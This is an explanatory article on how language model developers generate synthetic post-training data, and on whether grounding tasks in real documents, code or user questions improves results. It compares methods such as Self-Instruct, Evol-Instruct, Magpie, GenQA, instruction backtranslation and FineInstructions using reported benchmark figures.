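# Synthetic Data in Language Model Post-Training, With and Without Grounding in Real Data

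## Post-training data and the meaning of grounding

Synthetic data is training data that developers generate with a model, a program or a simulator instead of collecting it from real activity. Language model developers use a great deal of it in post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Some of it starts from a real item, such as a web page, a code repository or a person's question. The rest comes only from a model's own knowledge. Whether starting from a real item makes the trained model better is an empirical question, and it is harder to settle because researchers use "synthetic" in several senses.

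A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, a phase called pretraining. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Given a quiz question, it may well continue with more quiz questions, since quizzes on the web list one question after another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, make the same general point about the limits of a model trained only to predict the next word.

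Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Lambert (2026), in the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, counts three main methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert traces the term's first prominent public use to OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The talk also includes an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

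### The three methods and their records

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. In a typical example from Lambert, a standing instruction tells the chatbot to talk like a pirate, and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The training record ends with the chatbot's answer in pirate speech. Training raises the probability of each token of that answer, given the instruction, the question and the preceding tokens of the answer. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, training minimizes $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. This is the same objective as in pretraining, but usually only the response tokens count toward the loss.

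Preference tuning uses pairs of responses. In a record from O'Connor's *Instructions and Alignment (II)* (2025), a user has heard that garlic is a great natural antibiotic and asks whether it helps with colds. The preferred response says that garlic can help but may make you stink. The rejected one repeats the user's premise and guesses that garlic would help. Neither response is authoritative medical advice, but Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" response only has to be better than the alternative, so a model can learn from a pair in which both responses are wrong.

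A common way to use such pairs is to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score $r(x, y)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of choices between two items, people prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices likely under this model, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

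Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores responses with an automatic check instead of an opinion. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. A small program extracts the final number from the model's response and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a handful of unit tests, such as one confirming that a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the input 10. An RLVR record doesn't need to include a response, because the model writes several for each question during training, which shifts it toward those that passed. Developers may train on the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas SFT usually makes one or two passes over its data.

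### Who supplies each part

A record can contain a task, a response, and a label or reward. A person, a model or a program can supply any of these parts, and one record often combines parts from all three sources.

InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the early pattern, relied mostly on human data. Most of its prompts came from people using OpenAI's test interface, and hired labelers wrote examples of good responses. The labelers also compared the model's own responses, so even this data included text written by a model.

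Models can take over the human work of writing new tasks from a few examples, answering them, and picking the better of two answers. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method from 2022, used models for answering and comparing. People supplied only the original prompts and a list of principles. A model criticized and revised its own responses using the principles, and a model then chose between pairs of responses using the same list.

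Programs are less flexible but can be exactly right. One method in the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to produce both mathematics problems and their solutions. The way a pair of responses is generated can also determine their labels. Lambert describes asking a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, then asking again without the letter rule. The first poem becomes the chosen response to the full request and the second becomes the rejected one, so no one has to read the poems to label them.

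So "is this dataset synthetic?" often has no single answer. A dataset can have real tasks, model-written responses and rewards from a test suite.

### Why models took over much of the writing

Post-training needs material that is scarce on the web. Hall (2026) writes in *There is no posttraining data commons*, "Pretraining consumes documents, while posttraining consumes tasks." Developers could collect encyclopedias and forum threads that people had written for their own reasons. But few people write down a task along with everything needed to attempt it again and grade the result, so someone has to create these records.

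Human preference data is expensive and slow to collect. Lambert puts the cost of one human judgment at about $1 or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10, compared with less than a cent for a judgment from a model such as GPT-4o. A typical contract for human preference data delivers it in weekly batches over six weeks, and developers can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. A team using a model can change the instructions and generate a new dataset without going back to a vendor. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) likewise attributes the success of synthetic data in post-training to narrow objectives for which human annotation is costly or slow.

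A lower price would not have been enough without better data. Lambert dates the change to GPT-4-class models and holds that earlier ones, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, were too unreliable to write or supervise training data. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data*, a survey by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024), includes examples that make this threshold less clear. Code Alpaca is a set of 20,000 coding instructions that ChatGPT produced from 21 seed tasks, and WizardMath's developers used GPT-3.5 to write harder mathematics questions. Constitutional AI also predates GPT-4. Weaker models could evidently write usable data for some purposes. GPT-4 seems to have let developers trust model output more, especially when they used a model as a judge.

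The shift in scale was still large. InstructGPT's recipe used around 10,000 mainly human-written SFT examples, while Tülu 3, an open recipe that the research institute Ai2 published in 2024, used about a million, most of them synthetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes synthetic data's move from a niche technique to a core part of alignment and reasoning pipelines.

Synthetic data has replaced human data more fully in some parts of post-training than in others. By Lambert's account, it has largely done so in SFT, where models now write better answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference data, academic results from the two sources appear comparable, but the leading laboratories still pay for human judgments and guard them closely. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias,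 while model preference data has low noise and high bias. The price comparison therefore calls for some caution, because collecting more judgments averages out noise but does not remove a mistake that one model can repeat across all of its judgments.

### Synthetic, model-generated, grounded

In *Lecture 7* of an online course, Lambert gives the broadest definition in common use, that synthetic data is any training data "generated in some part from another AI model". This includes a model's answer to a real person's question, and *Definitions*, the glossary to Lambert's textbook, also includes existing text rewritten by a model. Many sources go further and treat "synthetic" and "model-generated" as the same thing. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines synthetic data as artificially generated instead of collected from real events, then refers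 to "model-generated data" without distinguishing the two.

Liu and colleagues define synthetic data as data generated by algorithms, generative models or simulations rather than created directly by people. An arithmetic exercise generated by a ten-line program is synthetic by this definition but not by Lambert's, which requires that an AI model be involved.

Synthetic data consists of examples that someone made for training, using any tool. Model-generated data is text that a language model wrote, whether the task it answers is real or invented. The two categories overlap heavily, but each includes examples that the other does not.

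Synthetic data is grounded when each example derives from a particular real item, such as a document, a code file, or a user's question. In ungrounded generation, the model gets a generic prompt and works from its own knowledge. The item in the prompt that steers a new example is called its seed.

| Example | Synthetic task? | Model-generated text? | Synthetic in Lambert's sense? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
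| A real user question that a model answers | No | The answer only | Yes | The task is itself real |
| A question that a model writes from a web page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the page |
| A question that a model invents from a generic prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An arithmetic problem that a program makes | Yes | No | No | No real item, but exact rules |

The first row causes the most trouble in practice. If training on such records improves a model, the improvement counts as a success for synthetic data under the broad definition, even though the questions came from people with actual needs. Such an experiment provides some evidence about model-written answers but very little about invented tasks.

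The last row is a reason not to treat "ungrounded" as another word for "unreliable". Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) argue in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* that the assumptions behind synthetic data matter at least as much as its link to collected data. A simulation of reliable rules, such as those of a game or the laws of gravity, can produce reliable data from little or no collected material, while bad assumptions can spoil data that starts from real records. The paper is about privacy and competition law, but its argument also applies to post-training data. A program that follows the rules of arithmetic can add two numbers correctly without a web page, but a model inventing a question about a medieval trade route has no comparable rules to follow.

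Researchers also use "grounding" to mean that a model's answer keeps to the material in its prompt. InstructGPT's developers measured this on tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input. In the results that O'Connor reproduces, InstructGPT added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for its predecessor, GPT-3. These rates describe a finished model's behavior, whereas "grounding" in the table refers to how someone made the training examples. A model could therefore keep to its prompt even after training on data that was not grounded in the table's sense.

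### Degrees of grounding

Many prompts provide more grounding than a generic prompt but less than a real document. *DS$^2$-Instruct* (2026) separates methods that steer a generator with keywords or topics from methods that convert web documents into instructions. A topic name is about the weakest seed. "Photosynthesis" limits the subject, but the generator still has to supply every fact in the question and the answer. *Eating the Rainbow*, a primer from the data company DatologyAI, notes the same limit for text written from scratch, which can only reproduce information already in the generator.

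A model told to write as a night-shift nurse will probably produce questions on different topics, and in a different tone, than one told to write as a chess coach, but the facts still come from the model. The persona may also be invented. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* describes a method called Self-Alignment Optimization, in which a model role-plays personas to write prompts, then writes the responses and judges them, with no human prompts or labels. The survey also describes CodecLM, which reduces a seed instruction to a few labels, such as task type, domain and difficulty, and has a model write new examples from those labels. Even if the seed is real, little of it reaches the generator.

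A paragraph is a stronger seed because it supplies facts, including facts the generator may not know. How much this helps depends on whether the generator keeps to them. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a fully synthetic training recipe that ties every fact the model should memorize to a real Wikipedia passage. The paper contrasts SYNTH with EntiGraph, an earlier method that writes new text about relations between the people and things in source documents and can introduce claims absent from them. Both methods put a document in the prompt, but they differ in how closely the output must follow it, so the kind of seed alone does not determine how grounded an example is.

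A runnable code repository constrains the generator most, because it can be used to check answers as well as to suggest questions. According to Hall, a reinforcement-learning task needs a world to act in, an intent, tools, and a grader. Here, the world is a snapshot of the repository with its dependencies. The intent can come from a real user's bug report, the tools are ordinary programming tools, and the project's own tests serve as the grader.

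Getting all four out of real repositories is hard. Hall describes how SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of coding tasks, was built, and training tasks are built the same way. SWE-bench started from a bit over 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a reported issue and changed a test. About 80% of those would not run properly, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later hired 93 experienced developers to review 1,699 of them, and the reviewers flagged more than two thirds for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other serious faults. OpenAI then released 500 tasks as "Verified", but a later audit found that about a sixth of those were broken. These tasks all came from real code and real requests, yet a fair number of the graders rejected correct work or tested for something that wasn't in the request.

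## Generating tasks from the model's own knowledge

Building tasks from real repositories is slow, and most candidate tasks fail during the process. The alternative that takes the least work is to ask a model for tasks without giving it any source material. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers who tried this gave the model less and less guidance, going from a list of example tasks to an almost empty prompt.

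### Growing and rewriting a seed list

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3, a base model, eight tasks (six human-written, two generated in earlier steps), and GPT-3 continued the list. It then wrote an input and an output for each new task. For classification tasks it wrote the label before the input, because it favored one label when it wrote the input first. For example, when it invented sentences for a grammar checker, it usually wrote grammatical ones.

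A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Simple rules also removed outputs that just repeated the input and tasks about images. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. The score is again ROUGE-L, this time computed against reference answers. An early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written data, scored 40.8.

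Yet many of the examples contained mistakes. One author checked 200 of them and judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks, but only 58% of the outputs to be correct. Only 54% of the examples had no fault. GPT-3 probably didn't learn many facts from its own answers, especially since many were wrong. Most of the improvement probably came from learning to answer a request and then stop, because before this training GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and to continue past the end of an answer.

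Stanford's Alpaca (2023) used the Self-Instruct method with a stronger model generating the data. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which already followed instructions, generated 52,000 examples from 175 seed tasks, and the Stanford team trained Meta's LLaMA on them. This was distillation, whereas Self-Instruct had trained GPT-3 on its own output. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, puts the Alpaca dataset at around 10 million training tokens, a fiftieth of Tülu 3's total.

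Neither recipe controls how hard the tasks are. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which ChatGPT rewrites existing tasks. For each of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, the researchers picked one of six operations at random. Five make the task harder: adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more reasoning steps, or attaching complicated input such as code. The sixth creates a new task on a rarer topic in the same domain. The researchers told ChatGPT to add no more than 10 to 20 words each time it made a task harder, so difficulty rose gradually over four rounds.

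ChatGPT then answered the new tasks. The filter dropped a rewrite if ChatGPT judged that it added nothing to the original, if it copied phrases such as "rewritten prompt" from the instructions, or if the answer contained only punctuation and filler words. It also dropped tasks whose answer was under 80 words and included "sorry", on the assumption that ChatGPT had struggled with them. This last rule roughly limits the difficulty to what ChatGPT would attempt, and none of the rules tests whether an answer is correct.

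The process yielded 250,000 instructions. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 of them and compared it with Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 conversations that real users had shared from ChatGPT. In human judgments, the new model's win rate was 3.8 points higher than Vicuna's on Vicuna's test and 12.4 points higher on the researchers' own test, which they had built to include more hard instructions, the kind Evol-Instruct is designed to produce.

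A later comparison by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, did not reproduce the advantage. They trained Llama 3 8B on each kind of data and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-corrected win rate was 9.7% for the shared conversations and 8.5% for Evol-Instruct, a difference small enough to be noise.

### Generic prompts and empty turns

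Chen, Qadri and colleagues (2024) used no seed tasks in *GenQA*. When they simply asked Gemini 1.0 Pro for a random color 1,000 times, they got only 33 different colors. When they had it list 100 colors and print the one at a position picked at random by a program, they got 383. Adding a second list, of variants of the chosen color, raised the number to 782.

Their question-writing prompts follow the same pattern. In one version, Gemini lists 60 topics, picks one by number, lists 60 subtopics, picks one of those, and writes a question and answer. The question must require expertise in the subtopic but *not* be about it. Without that wording, a request about cultural anthropology tended to produce questions such as who founded the field. Most prompts also end with a random instruction like "Be weird."

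Chen and colleagues had 11.1 million questions left after removing those whose first two sentences exactly matched another question's. Llama 3 8B did about as well when trained on this data as on Evol-Instruct or UltraChat, a set of simulated conversations, and did better on some chat tests.

Magpie uses even less steering. A chat model's input contains special markers that show who is speaking. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model still predicts text, so it continued with something a user might write, such as "What does 'sdrawkcaB' mean?" They then gave the same model that question as a normal prompt, and it answered. This produced 3 million examples from the 8B model, at an estimated $0.12 per thousand, and 1 million from the 70B model, at an estimated $1.10 per thousand.

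Xu and colleagues filtered the examples using Llama 3 8B's ratings of each question's clarity and difficulty, a reward model's scores for the answers, and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, to help find repeats. They kept 300,000 examples, favoring long answers. Llama 3 8B's base model, fine-tuned on the filtered examples from the 70B model, won 25.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Meta's official chat version, which had preference tuning and over 10 million training examples, won 22.9%. Fine-tuning the base model on WildChat, a set of 652,000 conversations between real users and GPT models, gave 14.6%. The official model scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, at 20.6% to 18.9%.

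Magpie may not be entirely ungrounded. Llama 3 had learned from millions of post-training examples, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it retains an implicit memory of the instructions in them. If so, giving it an empty user turn partly recovers the kind of prompts that Meta collected. Real users may therefore have influenced the output, even though the generator's prompt contains no real examples.

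### Personas and topic lists

Including a short description in the prompt restores some control over what the model generates without supplying a document. For part of GenQA, Gemini wrote a list of topics in advance, and a program inserted one at random into each prompt. Chen and colleagues compared several prompt types, using 3,000 questions from each. Combining a supplied topic with a list of subtopics, or using the two nested lists, produced the least repetitive sets. A plain request for a complex question produced a much more repetitive set.

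GLAN, a Microsoft method from 2024, expands the topic list into a detailed hierarchy. GPT-4 divides human knowledge into fields and disciplines, lists the subjects in each, drafts a syllabus for every subject, and writes questions on the concepts in the syllabus. This makes it harder to miss a whole discipline, though every fact still comes from GPT-4.

Persona Hub, from Tencent AI Lab, varies prompts by changing the imagined person making the request. According to *Polypersona* (2025), it contains 1 billion personas drawn from web data, which developers can use to prompt for mathematics problems, logic puzzles, instructions, game characters and other content. The public release contains 200,000 personas, according to *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). Because the personas come from web data, Persona Hub has a slight connection to real data. Ai2 also used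 personas in Tülu 3.

Personas can add variety, but those a model invents can be too similar to one another. *Persona Generators* (2026) addresses this by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the code that produces the personas, keeping versions that cover more of the possible traits and opinions. The resulting personas were more varied than those from the baselines, and they matched real human traits better than those from baselines designed to copy population statistics.

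### Why the repetition persists

Newer models still repeat themselves. *Invent a Dataset* (Singh, Djurisic et al., October 2026) compared five frontier models with a system sold by the authors' company, Adaption. The models worked from eight short descriptions of datasets, such as legal questions and answers or used-car advertisements in Serbian, with no examples. The largest datasets had 20,000 examples.

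| Generator | Exact duplicates, 2,000 examples | Exact duplicates, 20,000 examples | Change in diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 6.2% | 8.9% | −8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 6.5% | Roughly flat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.6% | 12.4% | −7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.5% | 8.4% | −15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.2% | 18.8% | +0.4% |
| Adaption's system | 0.0% | 0.0% | +7% |

The score in the last column is based on how easily an embedding model can distinguish each example from the rest. The duplicate figures count only prompts that match word for word, and for the larger datasets they come from random samples of 2,000. Sampling can hide a lot of repetition. If every prompt in a set of 20,000 appeared twice, a sample would rarely include both copies of a given prompt, so only about 5% to 10% of the sample would look duplicated, depending on how one counts.

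Different models also generate similar questions. Among the medical examples that Singh and colleagues give, Claude Opus 5 generated a question about how doctors diagnose hypertension, and GLM-5.3 generated one about its diagnostic criteria.

The usual first remedy is to raise the sampling temperature. A model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$ and picks it with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. A higher $T$ flattens the distribution, so less likely tokens come up more often. Xu and colleagues tried values from 1.0 to 1.2 with Magpie and found that higher temperatures made the questions noticeably more varied and somewhat harder, but slightly worse in quality.

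Raising the temperature has a limited effect, though. If one opening word is 1,000 times as likely as another at $T = 1$, it is still about 316 times as likely at $T = 1.2$, since $1000^{1/1.2} \approx 316$. Cutting the ratio to 10 would take a temperature of 3, at which most models write gibberish. Temperature also applies to every token, so raising it to vary the choice of subject also adds unwanted randomness to details such as a drug dose or the last digit of a sum.

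Separate calls can also produce repeated questions, because the model has no access to its output from other calls. A question with a 1% chance of appearing in any one call will turn up about 200 times in 20,000 calls, however good the sampling is. Singh and colleagues found that diversity fell almost to zero for every model they tried when they requested one example at a time at the default temperature of 1.0. Diversity was highest when they requested as many examples as would fit in each call, presumably because the earlier questions were in context and the model could avoid repeating them. GenQA's lists also keep earlier items in context, and the random position adds variation from outside the model.

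Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 an empty prompt, and it returned random answers instead of questions. Two million calls produced 304,000 distinct answers (15%), compared with 85% for their list-based prompts.

Removing duplicates afterward is easy, but it can't add subjects the model never generated. More than half of the Magpie questions from the 70B model ask for information, and few involve mathematics or reasoning. On a two-dimensional map of question embeddings, that dataset covers all the areas occupied by Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a similar map, questions written from web documents spread more widely than GenQA's. Such maps are only rough evidence, because reducing embeddings to two dimensions distorts the distances between them.

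This work focuses more on variety than on correctness. Magpie's quality rating covers clarity, specificity and coherence, so a clear question with a false premise can pass. One sample question describes a cup of coffee that is lighter near the surface and darker below, then asks whether the model has ever observed this. Reward models can catch some bad answers, but they don't check them against outside sources.

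### Drawing out what the teacher already has

The Magpie results strongly support using ungrounded data. Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B generate 100,000 examples with Self-Instruct and 100,000 with Magpie, using no documents for either set. Training on the Self-Instruct data gave a win rate of 7.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 20.2% for the Magpie data. Because the same model wrote both sets, the difference must come from how the researchers drew out its knowledge. Xu and colleagues attributed Self-Instruct's poor result to new tasks that stayed too close to the patterns of the seed tasks.

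The results in mathematics were similar. After training on the 300,000 filtered examples from the 70B model, Llama 3 8B solved 47.9% of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Xu and colleagues then used the same technique to generate another 150,000 examples focused on mathematics, code and reasoning. Adding these to the training data raised the score to 63.1%. The official model still scored higher, at 71.7%, but much of the original gap had come from the choice of questions.

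The answers matter as well. When Xu and colleagues kept the 8B model's questions but had Qwen2 7B, a model of similar strength, write the answers, the win rate dropped from 22.7% to 15.0%. They conclude that Magpie depends little on the model that writes the answers, but a drop of about a third seems too large to support that. The lower win rate was still slightly above WildChat's 14.6%, so the questions were at least usable without Llama's own answers.

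More data of the same kind added little. Going from 300,000 to 3 million unfiltered examples from the 8B model raised the win rate from 22.0% to 23.0%. With the 70B model's data, 300,000 filtered examples gave a higher win rate (25.1%) than a million unfiltered ones (24.2%). These results would make sense if the data mostly teaches a student how to use abilities it already has, which doesn't take millions of examples.

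By 2026, the starting point was a model that could already answer questions well. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of each of three such models, each version on 20,000 medical examples from a different generator. Gemini 3.1 Pro then ranked the answers of the five versions and the untuned model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the version trained on data from Adaption's system came first on 54% of prompts, the untuned model on 25%, and the best version trained on a frontier model's data on 9%. For Gemma 4 31B, Adaption's version came first on 41%, the untuned model on 21%, and the other versions on 8% to 12% each. For Qwen3.5 9B, the untuned model came first most often, on 44% of prompts, compared with 38% for Adaption's version.

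On this measure, simply asking a frontier model for data did not improve a capable assistant and quite possibly made it worse. Magpie's student was a base model that still had to learn nearly everything about answering questions. A model that already answers medical questions at length has little to gain from 20,000 examples like "What class of anticoagulant is Dabigatran?"

The first-place shares probably exaggerate the damage, because versions trained on similar data compete with one another for first place, and a version that always came second would score zero. Adaption also chose the test prompts and sells the winning system.

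The variety of that system's examples may have made them less faithful to the request. Singh and colleagues scored them at 7.5 out of 10 for relevance to the description, compared with 8.9 for Claude Opus 5. They test the system as a single call that turns a description into a dataset, and don't describe its internal steps. The customer supplies no data, but the system might search the web or use stored documents, so its results can't be counted as a success for ungrounded generation.

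## Generating tasks from real documents

A model that writes thousands of questions from one generic prompt keeps repeating the same subjects. If each prompt contains a different web page, the subject changes with the page, and the page can supply facts the model hasn't learned. Methods for turning documents into training examples differ mainly in whether they take the answer, the question, both, or only an idea for a task from the page.

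### Writing the question for an existing answer

A lot of text on the web would make a good answer to the right question. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write those questions. They borrowed the idea from machine translation, where developers have a model translate human-written sentences in the target language back into the source language. Each resulting pair has a machine-written input and a human-written output, which the student learns to produce.

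Li and colleagues started with 3,200 question-and-answer pairs from Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA to write an answer $y$ to a question $x$, modeling $p(y \mid x)$, and another to write the question from the answer, modeling $p(x \mid y)$. They then had the second model write an instruction for each of 502,000 passages from ClueWeb, a crawl of popular web pages.

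For a passage about diamonds, the reversed model wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." For promotional text for a sports-coaching business, it wrote a request in which the owner asks for materials to give to parents, so the business's advertising became the training answer.

Many of the pairs were poor, so Li and colleagues had the forward model rate each one on a five-point scale. They trained an improved model on the best ones plus the Open Assistant pairs, then used it to rate the pairs again. They trained the final model, Humpback, on the 41,821 pairs rated highest in the second round and the original 3,200 Open Assistant pairs.

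Li and colleagues found that adding more web pairs without selecting them by rating did not improve a 7B model, whereas adding more highly rated pairs kept improving it. Yet the ratings were not very accurate. On 250 pairs that an expert had labeled, the expert considered only 52% of the improved model's picks high quality, compared with 88% of GPT-4's.

Humpback 65B won 83.7% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval, while a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples won 71.8%. The original AlpacaEval compares models against OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, so its win rates are much higher than those on AlpacaEval 2. Training on the web pairs alone worked no better than training on the human-written pairs, and the large improvement came from combining the two.

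A weakness of this design is that web text seldom reads like an assistant's reply. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) added a rewriting step in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*. They generated and filtered instructions for passages from Dolma, an open text collection, much as Humpback's developers had. They then gave the chat version of Llama 2 70B each instruction with its original passage and asked it to improve the passage as an answer.

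A Llama 2 70B student trained on 51,200 examples won 87.4% of comparisons when the passages were filtered but unedited, and 91.7% when they were filtered and rewritten. Rewriting without filtering gave 90.5%, so rewriting helped more than filtering. But rewriting means that a model writes the answer, and it can add information that the passage does not contain.

### Extracting pairs and combining facts

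Some web pages already contain both a question and an answer, such as a worked exercise or a forum thread. *MAmmoTH2* (2024) extracts question-answer pairs from such pages and then refines them, producing a dataset of 10 million pairs. Refining can remove page clutter or fill in steps that the original author left out. People had a reason to write these questions, so a model doesn't have to predict what someone might ask. However, most web pages contain no questions to extract.

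A document can also serve only as a source of ideas. OSS-Instruct, the method behind the Magicoder code models, gives a model a short fragment of open-source code and asks it to write a new programming problem inspired by the fragment, along with a solution. A few lines that parse dates might lead to a problem about overlapping calendar entries. The fragment moves the model away from the standard exercises it would otherwise produce, but does not determine the correct answer, so it is much weaker grounding than a runnable repository with its own tests.

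Source2Synth, by Lupidi, Gemmell and colleagues, uses the structure of its sources more fully. A developer supplies a data source, such as tables or linked articles, and the method generates examples that include intermediate reasoning steps. It then discards low-quality examples based on whether they are answerable. Suppose an article about a film links to one about its director. A question about where the film's director was born requires both articles, and the link provides the reasoning step between them. A model writing such a question from memory would have to recall both facts and their connection correctly.

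A simple prompt will not produce all the questions that a single article can support. Li, Lu and Zhao (2025) observe in *SELF-FOVEATE* that a generator tends to ask about the most prominent facts and skip the minor ones. Their method first lists the people, things and attributes in a text. It then treats some of these as answers and generates a question for each. It also combines several at random and generates a question that needs all of them. A third technique turns metaphors and other rhetorical passages into questions.

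On Wikipedia texts about films, this raised a diversity score based on word overlap to 0.563, from 0.406 for a method that generates questions from the same texts in one step. Supplying a different page for each prompt therefore prevents only some of the repetition, because questions about the same page can still be much alike.

### Fitting real questions to documents

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, used real people's questions to decide what to ask about a page. Their pipeline has five steps:

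1. They collected about 21.5 million questions and requests from forums, search engines, chatbot logs and existing datasets.
2. A small model replaced the specific parts of each question with labeled slots. One resulting template asks what effects a certain condition has, with a slot for "a medical or psychological condition". This step produced about 18 million templates, each with a description of the kind of document that could fill it.
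3. An embedding model matched each document to six templates, one based on the whole text and five on different stretches of it.
4. Another small model filled in the slots and answered the question, taking at least 80% of the answer word for word from the document. To save computation, it wrote only the beginning and end of each excerpt, and a program copied the rest.
5. A judge model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and Patel and colleagues kept those that scored at least 4.

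The pipeline produced more than a billion pairs, and no template accounts for more than 0.09% of them. Patel and colleagues used the data for pretraining, so their results are only indirect evidence about post-training. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 300 billion tokens each. The model trained on FineInstructions scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of questions from academic benchmarks, compared with 24.0% for a model trained on ordinary documents from the same collection and 27.1% for one trained on an earlier method's question-answer pairs.

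All of these models learned from real documents, so the experiment compares ways of using documents and doesn't test whether documents are better than a model's memory. The improvement was uneven. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension, the FineInstructions model scored 38.0%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary pretraining. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, the scores were 20.9% and 20.4%. Much of the benefit seems to have come from practice at answering questions, and there is little sign that the model learned more facts.

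### Imagining who would ask

Zhu and colleagues built the SynthQuestions dataset on the idea that a real question comes from a particular person who has read something and wants something done. In their method, called attributed grounding, they first infer a plausible document, user and motive for real questions, then use the results as examples for generating new questions.

Zhu and colleagues began with 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets and removed incomplete, non-English and repetitive ones. The chat version of Llama 3 70B then scored each opening question on seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and real-world application. About 29,000 questions met all seven, and the researchers named this set RealQuestions. For each question, the model picked out key concepts, a Google search for them returned a document, and the model described a situation in which someone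 reading that document would ask the question.

The smaller Llama 3 8B chat model generated new questions using a web page and some of these worked examples as input. It first generated a user and a motive, then wrote what that user would ask.

One of the pages was the abstract of a medical paper about finding thyroid cancer. The paper uses multiplex PCR, a laboratory technique that copies several stretches of DNA at once, to look for several mutations in thyroid cells taken with a fine needle. According to the abstract, more than 20% of people have a thyroid nodule that can be felt by hand, and 95% of nodules are harmless.

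From this, the model wrote a scenario in which a medical researcher has been reading about the limits of current tests, has a set of needle samples, and wants to develop a diagnostic tool. The resulting question is how to design a tool that uses multiplex PCR to identify several mutations at once in such samples. In the question, the tool should also address the limits of current tests, for example, that needle sampling often misses cancer when doctors try to tell malignant from benign follicular growths.

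SynthQuestions prompts its generator to make each question demanding and to avoid tasks that only require copying from the page. A simpler method might have asked what percentage of thyroid nodules are harmless, a number given in the abstract. Each question must also include any details from the page that are needed to answer it, since the model trained on the example won't have the page. The thyroid question therefore includes the technique, the type of sample and the weakness of the existing test.

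Zhu and colleagues do not say which model wrote the answers for supervised fine-tuning. The rule that each question must stand alone suggests that this model was not given the page either. If so, the thyroid question is grounded in the abstract, but any facts in the answer that are not in the question came from what the model had learned in training.

### Removing the document

Zhu and colleagues tested their method by generating questions without documents, users or motives. They trained Llama 3 8B on 100,000 examples of each kind. In the two versions without documents, the generator saw human questions as examples, either a set of similar ones or a random set. In another test, the researchers left out only the documents they had added for mathematics and code.

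| Training data (100,000 examples) | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.63 | 58.30 |
| Full method, general web pages only | 15.50 | 50.34 |
| No documents, similar human questions as examples | 10.85 | 45.26 |
| No documents, random human questions as examples | 10.64 | 43.77 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the full method was ahead by about five points, and leaving out the mathematics and code documents made almost no difference. On GSM8K, the full method was ahead by 13.0 and 14.5 points, but leaving out those documents lowered its score by 8.0 points. More than half of the GSM8K advantage therefore came from choosing documents on relevant subjects.

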